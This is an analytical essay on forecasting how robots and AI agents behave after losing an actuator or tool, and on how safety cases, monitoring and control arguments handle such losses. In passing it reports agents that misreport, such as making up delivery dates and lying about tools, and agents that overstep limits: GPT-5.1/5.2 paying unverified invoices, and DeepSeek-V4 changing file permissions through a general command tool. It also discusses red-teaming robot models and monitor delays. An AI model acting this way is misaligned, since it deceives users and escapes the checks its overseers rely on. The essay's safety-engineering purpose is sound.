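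The forecaster therefore has to choose which losses to test, and can start with the most likely ones. If each of the 18 motors independently has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, the 171 possible losses of one or two motors account for 99.6% of missions with any failure. But failures often share a cause. One cut cable can disable all three motors in a leg, so the sweep should also include the six three-motor losses that disable a whole leg, even if it skips the other 810. Likewise, if five tools depend on the same login service, the forecaster should remove all five together.

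Symmetry can further reduce the number of test runs. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests a four-legged robot intact and with failures of the left front leg, the left hind leg and both hind legs. It omits the right-side versions because they were expected to give similar results. This is risky for a policy without built-in symmetry, so a few mirrored cases are worth checking.

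For software agents, one can also remove the tracking tool, see what the agent uses instead, remove that too, and repeat. With 12 tools, this takes at most 12 rounds from any starting point, and it covers the combinations in which the agent also loses its preferred fallback.

There is little direct evidence on how well sweeps forecast real removals. Simulated robots have tended to do somewhat better than real ones, so a forecaster should lower the predicted performance a little. A related method has been properly tested on language models. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took recent conversations, replaced the old model's reply with one from a new model, and counted undesired behaviours in the new replies, such as lying about tools. The predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000,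 a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly tenfold, and the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

A forecaster could do the same with the model unchanged and one tool deleted. The remaining tools would still have to respond, and live ones could do real damage. OpenAI had another language model write the tools' replies, with access to past calls and a copy of the code the agent was working on. A discriminator could then barely tell simulated runs from real ones. The simulation might work less well after a tool is removed, because the agent may make calls with few precedents in the records. OpenAI also mostly simulated a single reply, which would show an agent's first fallback but not what it does if that fails.

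### Searching for hazards

A sweep mainly shows what usually happens after an actuator or tool is removed. To find out what could go wrong, a forecaster can use the algorithm that builds the behaviour-performance map but keep the worst run of each type instead of the best.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, searched for low-reward runs of trained policies by varying the starting conditions, such as the obstacles in front of a two-legged walker or the initial push on a landing spacecraft. With 5,000 tests per method, MAP-Elites found 30% more failures than random testing for the walker, up to 206% more for the spacecraft and up to 12% more for a simulated taxi.

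Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. For the spacecraft, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more types of behaviour than random testing, but for the walker and the taxi there was no clear difference. The results also depended on how the researchers defined a type of behaviour. Novelty Search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores reward, found 90% more walker failures than random testing under one definition and about 20% fewer under another. MAP-Elites was more consistent and outperformed random testing under all four definitions.

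The method also works on much larger policies. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their search varied 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, along with some colours. It sorted scenes by the model's internal activations at the start of a run, to find scenes the model represented differently. One model, π0.5, succeeded in 98.4% of the standard tasks but only 38.0% of runs in difficult scenes the search found. A search that only maximized failures kept returning to a few similar scenes.

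Neither study removed an actuator, but adding that would be simple. The search would vary which part fails, when it fails and what is nearby. It would score each run by harm, such as the force on a bystander or the money sent without permission, and keep the most harmful run for each type of strategy. It should also keep cases in which the agent fails every time, which Zhao and colleagues scored zero because they wanted some successful runs for training.

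A hazard search can prove that a harmful strategy is possible in the simulator, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. It also can't estimate how often harm occurs, because it selects for harmful cases. Random testing can. If 5,000 random runs cause no harm, the true rate for runs of that kind is below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. The two methods therefore work well together. Both will miss any kind of harm that the designers forgot to measure, which is a serious weakness because many of the surprising strategies relied on something nobody had thought about.

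### Predictors trained on an agent's behaviour

With enough recorded runs, a forecaster can train a neural network to predict what an agent will do next. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this on four agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Two agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan by simulating future moves. A third, DRC, has no separate planner but behaves as if it plans, and the fourth, IMPALA, doesn't appear to plan.

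A prediction counted as correct only if it matched all five of the agent's next actions. After training on 50,000 moves, the predictor was correct for MuZero 40% of the time when it received only the current position and action, and 87% of the time when it also received MuZero's plan. Thinker's plans improved accuracy about as much. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved it only moderately.

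If errors are independent, forecasting all five actions correctly 87% of the time means forecasting each one correctly about 97% of the time. At that rate, a forecast of 50 actions would be completely right about a quarter of the time. A forecast of the general strategy could still be right even if some of the forecast actions are wrong.

Chung and colleagues also ran DRC and IMPALA in a learned simulation of the game and gave the predictor the result. This worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, as long as the simulation was accurate. When the researchers deliberately made it less accurate, simulation-based predictions of actions generally got worse by more than plan-based ones. In a poor simulation, an agent can end up in situations it never met in training and behave differently than in the real game. Simulating a removal could cause the same problem if the simulator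 models the damage badly.

The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the blue square had no effect on the reward, so the agents didn't need to represent it. The reward also leaves out many side effects, so activations may not help predict those either.

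Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict from DRC's activations which squares the agent would step on and where it would push the boxes. These did far better than classifiers given only the board. In one example, the agent considered an obvious route, found that it was blocked and formed a longer one. Changing these activations also steered the agent, which shows that the plans influence what it does.

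Such classifiers could in principle detect a compensating strategy as it forms, before the agent carries it out. This would give a few moments' warning after a removal. A longer warning would require simulating the removal and reading the agent's plan in the simulation. The classifiers might also stop working once the agent loses an actuator or tool, and neither Sokoban study tested a removal.

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) come closer to the problem in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, a study of language models. They trained a copy of a model to predict, from a single run with the full prompt, how much deleting part of that prompt would change the original model's answer. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.65. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.52 and 0.42 from the same run.

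A list of tools is also part of a prompt, so this approach might extend to deleted tools. However, the deleted parts were pieces of reasoning problems, and the predictor estimated only whether the answer would change, not what the new answer would be. With a second model, performance on problem types left out of training ranged from 0.37 to 0.65, and rose to 0.64 to 0.85 after some training on them. The training data for a forecaster should probably include some real removals.

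Those examples could come partly from other agents. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, trained a predictor on bargaining and negotiation games between 13 language models and tested it on 91 unfamiliar agents. Given up to 16 of an agent's earlier games, it predicted that agent's next decision better than a large language model asked directly. A predictor trained on many agents' responses to lost tools might need only a few trial removals to adjust to a new agent.

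### Estimates from logged data

Companies often have large logs of what their agents did before a removal. Suppose the courier's log contains 10,000 trips from before its first lift was masked, which raised the corridor's probability from 0.07 to 0.70 and the ramp's from 0.03 to 0.30. The standard way to estimate the new policy's results from the old log is

estimate = (1/n) Σ r × π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)

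Here r is the logged result of action a in situation x, π₀ is the old policy and π is the new one. Each ramp trip gets a weight of 0.30/0.03 = 10. About 300 of the 10,000 logged trips used the ramp, with a harm of 5 each, so the estimated harm per trip is 300 × 10 × 5/10,000 = 1.5. This estimate is correct and doesn't require blocking the lift.

Now suppose the old policy never used the ramp and took the lift with probability 0.93. After losing the lift, the courier retrains and takes the ramp 30% of the time. The true harm is again 1.5, but the estimate is 0 no matter how many of the old policy's trips are logged, because none of them use the ramp.

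Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study the case where the old policy gives zero probability to something the new policy might do. They proved that the inverse propensity score estimate of the new policy's expected result is then too low, on average, by exactly the expected result of the missing actions. When the result being measured is harm, the estimate in effect treats everything the agent has never done as harmless.

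The forecaster can at least use the log to estimate how much of the new policy's behaviour is missing from it. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the expected average weight and the share of the new policy's choices missing from the log add up to 1. In the example, the 7% of trips that used the corridor have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0. The average is 0.70, so 30% of the new behaviour is missing from the log. If no trip can cause a harm above 5, the forecaster can add 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 to the estimate as a worst case.

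They compared three remedies:

- **Allow only actions in the log.** This removes the bias, but in their experiments it led to poor policies.
- **Fill in the missing results with a guess.** A model trained on the logged results worked well when it was accurate and badly when it wasn't. Assuming the worst was safer but often too cautious.
- **Limit how far the new policy can depart from the log.** This performed well throughout, and Sachdeva and colleagues recommend it.

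The first and third are ways to design a policy, so they don't help predict what an existing one will do. A designer could still use them to make an agent's fallback more predictable, by allowing only actions with a track record after the loss of an actuator or tool.

Newer work mostly uses outside information. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) uses descriptions of actions to evaluate ones that never appear in the log. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from other settings. For a shop, that might mean the records of another shop whose agent never had the missing tool. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) predicts a new policy's longer-term results from a short initial period, so applying it here requires removing the tool for a trial.

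Frozen policies that always make the same choice in the same situation are the hardest case. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) notes that existing estimators fail drastically on such policies' logs, because the logs contain no alternative choices. Long tasks are also difficult because the weights multiply across steps. Five consecutive steps with a weight of 10 each give a combined weight of 100,000, so a single logged run could determine the whole estimate.

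Reweighting a log can't show how a robot will move after a motor fails. The log may contain every command the damaged robot will give, but it records how the undamaged robot responded. Logs are therefore more useful for deleted tools than for broken actuators. Even for deleted tools, the forecaster must already know the new policy's probabilities, because the old log doesn't show which strategy the agent will adopt.

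### Asking a language model what it would do

The cheapest method is to ask the shop agent what it would do without its tracking tool. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well such answers predict behaviour, though not for lost tools. They used 12 versions of language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and nine sets of tests, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy. They compared each model's measured behaviour across situations with several predictions:

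| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The models also did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, so their answers seem to reflect general knowledge of how such agents behave. The most advanced models were not detectably better at predicting themselves.

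Models also underestimated their own harmful behaviour, predicting rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. A model asked whether it would invent a delivery date is therefore likely to give too favourable an answer. It would be better to ask about AI agents in general, or to ask which of two situations is more likely to cause the behaviour. The second approach raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22 without showing the model the exact questions.

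Researchers disagree about whether models have special access to their own tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics attribute this advantage to similarity, because models are better at predicting models like themselves and each model is most like itself. A forecaster can use accurate self-predictions whichever explanation is right, but their accuracy has been low so far.

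Deleting a tool from a model's list and running the model on simulated tasks is usually better than asking the model what it would do without the tool, and anyone who can ask can also run this test. Asking is mainly useful for deciding which removals to test first, or for tasks too long or dangerous to simulate.

### How to run a fair test

In a fair test, forecasters would record their predictions before the actuator or tool is removed. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI similarly recorded predicted rates for 20 undesired behaviours, then measured the actual rates afterwards. One baseline assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an account of the study, reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor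 of 1.5.

That subset makes a "no change" baseline look worse than it is, because it leaves out the cases where little changed. A test of removals should report all its cases. Its baseline should be the guess that the agent uses the lost part less and otherwise behaves as before:

| Level | What the forecaster records | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Probability that the agent finishes the task | Its old success rate on runs that hardly used the lost part |
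| Performance | A range for speed, time or error rate | Its old performance on those runs |
| Strategy | A probability for each type of strategy, including "something else" | Its old choices, with the lost part's share spread over the others |
| Side effects | A probability for each effect on a list | The old rate of each effect |

If the agent always used the lost part, the first two baselines could come from a simulation in which the agent keeps its old behaviour and the part does nothing.

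Suppose the shop agent loses its tracking tool. Over many runs, it uses a substitute 60% of the time, reports the problem 30% of the time and makes up a date 10% of the time. A forecaster had predicted 70%, 20% and 10%, while the baseline had predicted 90%, 5% and 5%. Each run's score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for what happened and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. The forecaster averages 0.56 and the baseline 0.70. A forecast of the true percentages would still average 0.54, because single runs vary by chance. The forecaster therefore achieved about 87% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

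The number of different removals matters more than the number of runs. A thousand runs without the tracking tool are weak evidence of what happens without the refund tool. A method no better than the baseline has only about a 1% chance of beating it on at least nine of ten independent removals. Someone other than the forecasters should pick the removals at random, including some that the agent never encountered in training. The forecasters could run any simulations beforehand, but the test should use the real robot, or the real agent program connected to a copy of the shop.

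Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so reviewers who haven't seen the forecasts should record every change they notice beyond the task. The organizers should separately count those that no forecaster listed. Forecasters should lose points for giving high probabilities to effects that never occur, because otherwise their best tactic would be to predict every hazard they could think of.

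## Safety cases that assume a fixed set of actions

Some safety arguments for a robot or software agent hold whatever the agent does with the actions it has left after losing an actuator or tool. A company that relies on such an argument when seeking approval doesn't need to predict how the agent will compensate for the loss. Other arguments rely on how the agent behaves while all its parts work, and they may fail when it loses one. The difference depends on how the safety case uses the list of possible actions.

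### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example of an inability argument. The template deals with cyberattacks that a language model might make easier.

These safety cases use a notation with three main parts. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help a novice attack a power station". Evidence is anything that bears on a claim, such as a test result or an expert's opinion. An argument connects the two, usually by decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, for example one for each method of attack. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with one that can, such as a claim about a test score.

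Each argument also rests on an assumption, which Goemans and colleagues write down as a side-claim. A decomposition assumes that the list of narrower claims is complete, and a substitution assumes that the test represents the real task. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false despite the evidence.

In the template, the developer starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert, ranked below a cybersecurity apprentice, uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string in a computer system, and sets a pass mark based on how well people at different skill levels do. If the model scores below the mark even after testers have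 tried hard to bring out its best performance, the developer treats the claim as supported.

Both the risk models and the tests depend on a list of possible actions. The risk models assume that the developer has thought of every important route to harm, and the tests assume that the model had every tool that it or an attacker could obtain. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that AI models' large action space makes it hard to claim that any safety analysis is complete, and they call this uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for safety cases in this field.

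The problem also affects safety cases for more capable systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, confidence in an inability argument should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, and developers will then need to argue from safeguards too. The Institute still expects those later arguments to include some inability claims.

### Gaining tools and losing them

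Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments about advanced AI into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it couldn't do so given measures such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge it safe.

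They expect developers to rely on these roughly in this order as systems become more powerful.

Both papers mainly consider what happens when a system gains tools. Goemans and colleagues advise testers to add a web browser, agent software and extra training, since each can greatly improve a model's score. Clymer and colleagues worry that users will later find better supporting software than the testers did. They suggest either arguing that such advances will be small or watching for them and reassessing.

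The four kinds of argument depend on context to different degrees. An inability argument is meant to hold almost anywhere, while a control argument holds only where the control measures are in place. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object to judging a model's capabilities apart from its use. They cite a British defence standard under which a safety case justifies a system "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Their scheme puts the argument about the model inside a larger one about the whole system, including its backups, monitoring and human oversight.

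To account for later changes, Clymer and colleagues limit each safety case to a deployment window, after which regulators would reassess the system. The developer has to show that the system will remain incapable throughout that window, even if it learns or someone modifies it. Goemans and colleagues call for one protocol for revising the case when circumstances change and another for taking the model offline quickly in an emergency.

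Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this starts too late. In established safety engineering, they say, a safety case begins with development and continues until the system is decommissioned. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design. Tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe. They also criticize the branch of Goemans and colleagues' template that covers novel attacks, because it goes from claim to evidence without an argument in between. That branch contains the protocols for revision and emergencies, so it is also where the template would most naturally address the loss of a tool.

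None of these four structures has a separate step for losing a tool. Clymer and colleagues' word "modified" could cover it, as could a protocol for revising the case. Habli and colleagues come closest, because designers include backups on the assumption that parts fail. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, which could include a lost tool if someone first recognized the loss as a hazard.

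### Three forms of claim

How a removal affects a claim depends on which policies the claim covers. Let H(π) again be the expected harm from policy π, and let *h* be the most harm the approver will accept.

| Claim | In symbols | After a removal, if the remaining actions work as before |
|---|---|---|
| No sequence of actions can do this harm | H(π) ≤ h for every possible policy | Still true |
| The system can always avoid this harm | H(π) ≤ h for at least one possible policy, from every situation it may be in | May become false |
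| This policy will not do this harm | H(π) ≤ h for the policy in use | Unknown until someone analyses or tests the new behaviour |

The first row follows from the inequality for the worst achievable harm, which can't rise when the set of policies shrinks. Inability and control arguments make claims of this kind. For control arguments, "as before" has to include the control measures. If a monitoring system shares a login with the lost tool and stops working when the tool is lost, the claim may become false even though the agent has fewer tools.

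Test scores are imperfect evidence for inability arguments because they measure what a model did, not the best it could have done. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5 wrote fewer correct plans. A model that fails a test of a dangerous capability with thirty tools might therefore pass it with ten. Testers who want an upper limit on a model's ability should try short, well-chosen lists of tools as well as long ones.

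Losing an actuator or tool most threatens the claim that a system can always avoid harm, because the lost part may be the brake or check that the claim relies on. Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second and can detect a person 1.5 metres ahead. Its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so it stops within v²/2a = 0.5 metres. If the brakes fail, reversing the motors slows it by only 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop and could hit a person who steps out 1.5 metres ahead.

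The claim can still be true if the robot loses its brakes while parked, because it can then stay below about 1.7 metres per second, the speed from which its motors can stop it in 1.5 metres. Whether the loss is dangerous therefore depends on how fast the robot is moving when the brakes fail, so the safety case has to cover the moment of failure as well as the time after it.

The emergency protocol in Goemans and colleagues' template also depends on the claim that the developer can always take the model offline. They note that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to do so, and that nobody can withdraw an open model once others have copied it.

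Trustworthiness arguments are about the policy in use. Clymer and colleagues require tests in a wide variety of circumstances and warn about differences between the tests and the real setting. A missing tool is one such difference, unless the policy was also tested without that tool. The old results still apply if the policy is frozen, never used the tool, and observes the same things without it. Otherwise the developer needs new evidence, such as a test with the tool removed. Deference arguments have the same weakness, because the advisers judged a system that still had the tool. An adviser may also lose a tool of its own.

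### When damage changes the body

Physical damage can make even the first kind of claim false, because it changes what the remaining commands do. Suppose a robot dog stands with its feet at the corners of a rectangle 40 cm long and 30 cm wide. Its centre of mass is above the middle of the rectangle, and the robot stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area between its feet. The nearest edge of that area is 15 cm from the middle, so no command that slowly shifts the body by up to 10 cm can topple the robot.

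If the robot loses its right front leg, the other three feet form a triangle whose longest side passes through the middle of the old rectangle. If the leg made up a tenth of the robot's weight, centred directly above the foot, losing it moves the centre of mass about 2.7 cm inside the triangle. A 10 cm shift towards the missing leg now topples the robot. If the leg instead loses power and folds, the robot still carries its weight and may have no margin.

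Although the robot gained no new command, the inequality doesn't apply, because it requires each policy's harm, H(π), to be the same before and after the damage, and here H(π) has changed for every policy. An actuator that moves against command can be even worse, since it may do harm whatever the policy does. The developer therefore has to prove the claim again for the damaged body, using equations or a simulation that include the damage.

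Software can have the same problem. A payment tool might be programmed to check with a fraud filter before it sends money, but to go ahead if the filter doesn't respond. If the filter goes down, the agent's list of tools stays the same, but its payment tool becomes more dangerous.

### A payment agent before and after

Consider an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It can read invoices, use a verification tool to check who owns a bank account, send payments and write to a clerk. It handles 5,000 invoices a year, averaging $400 each. In 1% of them, a fraudster has replaced the supplier's account number. The verification tool catches 98% of these, so one fraudulent invoice a year gets through, costing the company $400.

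The top claim in this part of the safety case is that payments to wrong accounts cost less than $1,000 a year. One side-claim is that the verification tool is available and works.

| Supporting claim | With the verification tool | After the tool is lost |
|---|---|---|
| No calls by the agent can move more than $10,000 a day | True, because the bank enforces a limit | Still true, if the bank's limit doesn't depend on the tool |
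| The agent can pay genuine suppliers on time and keep fraud losses below $1,000 | True | False, unless the clerk can check the accounts quickly enough |
| The agent checks every account and pays only if the check succeeds | Supported by 2,000 test invoices, none of which it paid unchecked | Unsupported, because the tool worked in every test |

The agent might now stop and write to the clerk, or it might pay anyway, as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did when a benchmark task lacked its verification tool. If it pays a share *q* of the invoices unchecked, and fraudulent invoices are as likely as others to be among them, the expected loss is 50 × *q* × $400 = $20,000*q* a year. That is between $0 and $20,000, all of it within the bank's limit.

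By this calculation, the top claim holds only if *q* is below 5%. The company can be 95% confident of that if it removes the tool in a realistic test and the agent pays none of 59 independent invoices. It would need a separate test with the tool present but failing, because success with one kind of loss has been a poor predictor of success with the other.

Most of this would be unnecessary if the bank accepted a payment only with a one-time code that the verification service issues after a successful check. The company could then claim that no sequence of calls can pay an unchecked account. When the service goes down, payments stop and genuine suppliers have to wait. The claim holds only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a company credit card, and nobody switches off the code requirement because suppliers are complaining.

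### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a DC-10 airliner was cruising at 37,000 feet when a disk in its tail engine broke apart. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, any one of which could have kept it controllable. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the official US investigation, fragments cut the lines of two systems, and the engine's failure tore away parts of the third. The pilots could no longer move the rudder, elevators or ailerons.

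The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems too unlikely to need a procedure. In training, pilots practised losing only two. Yet a Boeing 747 had lost all four of its hydraulic systems over Japan in 1985, and more than 500 people died.

A safety case can underestimate the chance of losing every redundant system if it multiplies their failure probabilities as though the failures were independent. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and each fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a trillion. But if a single event that destroys all three happens on one flight in 10 million, the true risk is about 100,000 times higher. These figures are illustrative, but the DC-10 had the same weakness, because all three of its hydraulic systems had parts within reach of debris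 from one engine.

The crew found that they could steer with the two engines on the wings. More thrust on one side turned the nose, which made the aircraft roll and change direction, and more thrust on both sides made it climb. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger came to the cockpit and worked the throttles, one in each hand. The aircraft kept pitching up and down about once a minute, and a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect.

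The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure. The aircraft descended at about 27 feet per second in the last 20 seconds and broke up on the ground. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived and 112 died, including one passenger who died a month later. Investigators then had other DC-10 pilots attempt the landing in a simulator. They could control speed, direction or touchdown point separately, but hardly ever all three at once. The NTSB concluded that training would not have helped, and praised the crew.

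The adapters were people who understood how engines affect an aircraft's flight, could look out of a window at the damage, and could bring in another expert. Their success is good evidence that a machine may be able to produce effects beyond those its listed controls suggest, but it is weak evidence that a learned policy would find the same strategy. A frozen policy trained only with working hydraulics might have kept moving controls that no longer responded.

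NASA later automated the method. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) describes software for the MD-11, a similar three-engine airliner. The pilot selects a direction and an angle of climb or descent, and the computers adjust the engines to follow both. In August 1995, an MD-11 using this software made what NASA calls the first landing of a transport aircraft controlled only by its engines. Sixteen visiting pilots flew the system, and all made a good approach on their first try when it also followed the airport's landing signals.

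Although the engineers had chosen the compensating strategy in advance, one of the simulator's forecasts was badly wrong. It predicted that the aircraft would settle at a speed 20 knots higher without hydraulic pressure, but in flight it settled 20 knots lower. The team switched off all the hydraulics only at altitude, for 25 minutes. For the landings they left the normal controls unused but available, so the tests didn't include a landing after an actual loss of hydraulics.

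### Remedies and their costs

Developers can word their claims in terms of effects instead of tools. It is easy to check that an agent has no tool for changing file permissions, but DeepSeek-V4 changed permissions with a general command tool when Kaynar and colleagues allowed it. The claim that matters is that nothing the agent does can change the permissions on these files. This takes much more work to support, because someone has to examine every route, including the people the agent can ask for help.

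They should also record the conditions under which a claim holds. *AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation* (2026) argues that a safeguard is a property of the relationship between a model, the agents that use it and their environment. It proposes specifying which combination of the three each safeguard was calibrated for. In the payment example, the record would name the verification tool, so an engineer planning to remove it could see which claims to revisit.

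Analysing likely removals beforehand takes testing time, even if a removal sweep covers only the most probable losses and those with a shared cause. Burcham and colleagues describe a case in which such work seems to have helped. In 1974 a B-52 bomber lost the hydraulic controls in its tail. The crew improvised with the throttles and airbrakes, but when they lowered the landing gear, the aircraft lost 8,000 feet before they regained control, and it broke up on landing. All eight people aboard survived. The US Air Force then made test flights and wrote a procedure. When a similar failure occurred in 1981, the crew followed the procedure and landed hard enough to crack the fuselage, but nobody was hurt and the aircraft flew again after repairs. Two landings are too few to prove that the procedure made the difference.

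The analysis can also turn into paperwork, such as a long list of removals that nobody has tested. Habli and colleagues mention the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which highlighted the danger of safety cases becoming a bureaucratic exercise.

Monitoring can show when an assumption stops being true. A monitor could regularly ask the verification tool about one account known to be genuine and one known to be false. Checking only that the tool responds isn't enough, because a faulty tool may return plausible answers. The monitor also needs to detect faults quickly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for fast AI agents. An agent that makes one payment a minute could make 30 before anyone noticed a fault.

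Automatic responses to a detected fault have drawbacks. After Flight 232, the regulator required a valve in the DC-10 that closes when the third hydraulic system loses fluid, so that the rest of that system keeps working. The NTSB supported the change but pointed out that an ordinary leak could now cut off that system's power to the tail while the other two systems were working normally. Similarly, a monitor that stops all payments after one failed query would stop them even when the fault was minor.

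A safe stop should not depend on any part that the failure could also destroy. The crew of Flight 232 switched on a backup pump powered by an air-driven generator, but this didn't restore hydraulic power because the fluid was gone. The NTSB saw no inherent advantage in adding more hydraulic systems and recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power. Similarly, the bank should be able to freeze the payment agent without using the company's login service. An independent stop costs money and needs regular tests, since a fault in it could otherwise go unnoticed for years. Unlike the payment agent, which can wait for a clerk, some systems can't simply stop. An aircraft, for example, has to keep flying until it lands.

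Companies can review the withdrawal of a tool as they would review a new one. Carlucci and colleagues examined what AI developers have published about their internal use of AI agents. They found a named role with authority to expand a deployment, but none with authority to scale it back, and no named owner for decisions to pause or restrict a system. The companies may have such people without saying so, but outsiders can't tell who would be responsible for checking what else is affected when a tool is withdrawn.

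A tool with a security flaw may have to be withdrawn before there is time for a review. The company can then pause the tasks that depend on it and hold the review before restarting them. Reviewers should also consider withdrawals together. Removing the verification tool or ending a clerk's telephone checks of accounts may be acceptable while the other check remains, but two teams that each approve one of these changes could leave the agent with no check.

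### Are fewer permissions always safer?

Security engineers usually give software only the permissions it needs, and they might object that removing a tool can only make an agent safer. They are right about the worst harm the agent could do, as long as everything else works as before. Limiting permissions is especially useful against attackers, who can't misuse a tool the agent doesn't have.

It also works well if the agent might be trying to do harm. Control arguments assume that some systems will follow the most harmful strategy they can find. Such an agent would skip a verification tool it was free to ignore, so removing the tool would reduce safety only slightly.

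Most agents companies use today are probably closer to a fallible employee than to a saboteur. The payment agent uses its verification tool because its instructions say so, and the tool prevents about 98% of fraud losses. Removing it leaves the worst case at $10,000 a day but could raise the expected loss from $400 to $20,000 a year. The effect of removing a tool from an agent like this depends on whether the tool acts on the world or informs the agent, and on whether the agent still has a task that needs it.

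A company that wants to reduce an agent's permissions can start by removing the tools that take actions, and remove a check only together with the actions that depend on it. For example, if it removes the payment and verification tools together and tells the agent that paying suppliers is no longer its job, the agent has neither the means nor a reason to make unverified payments.
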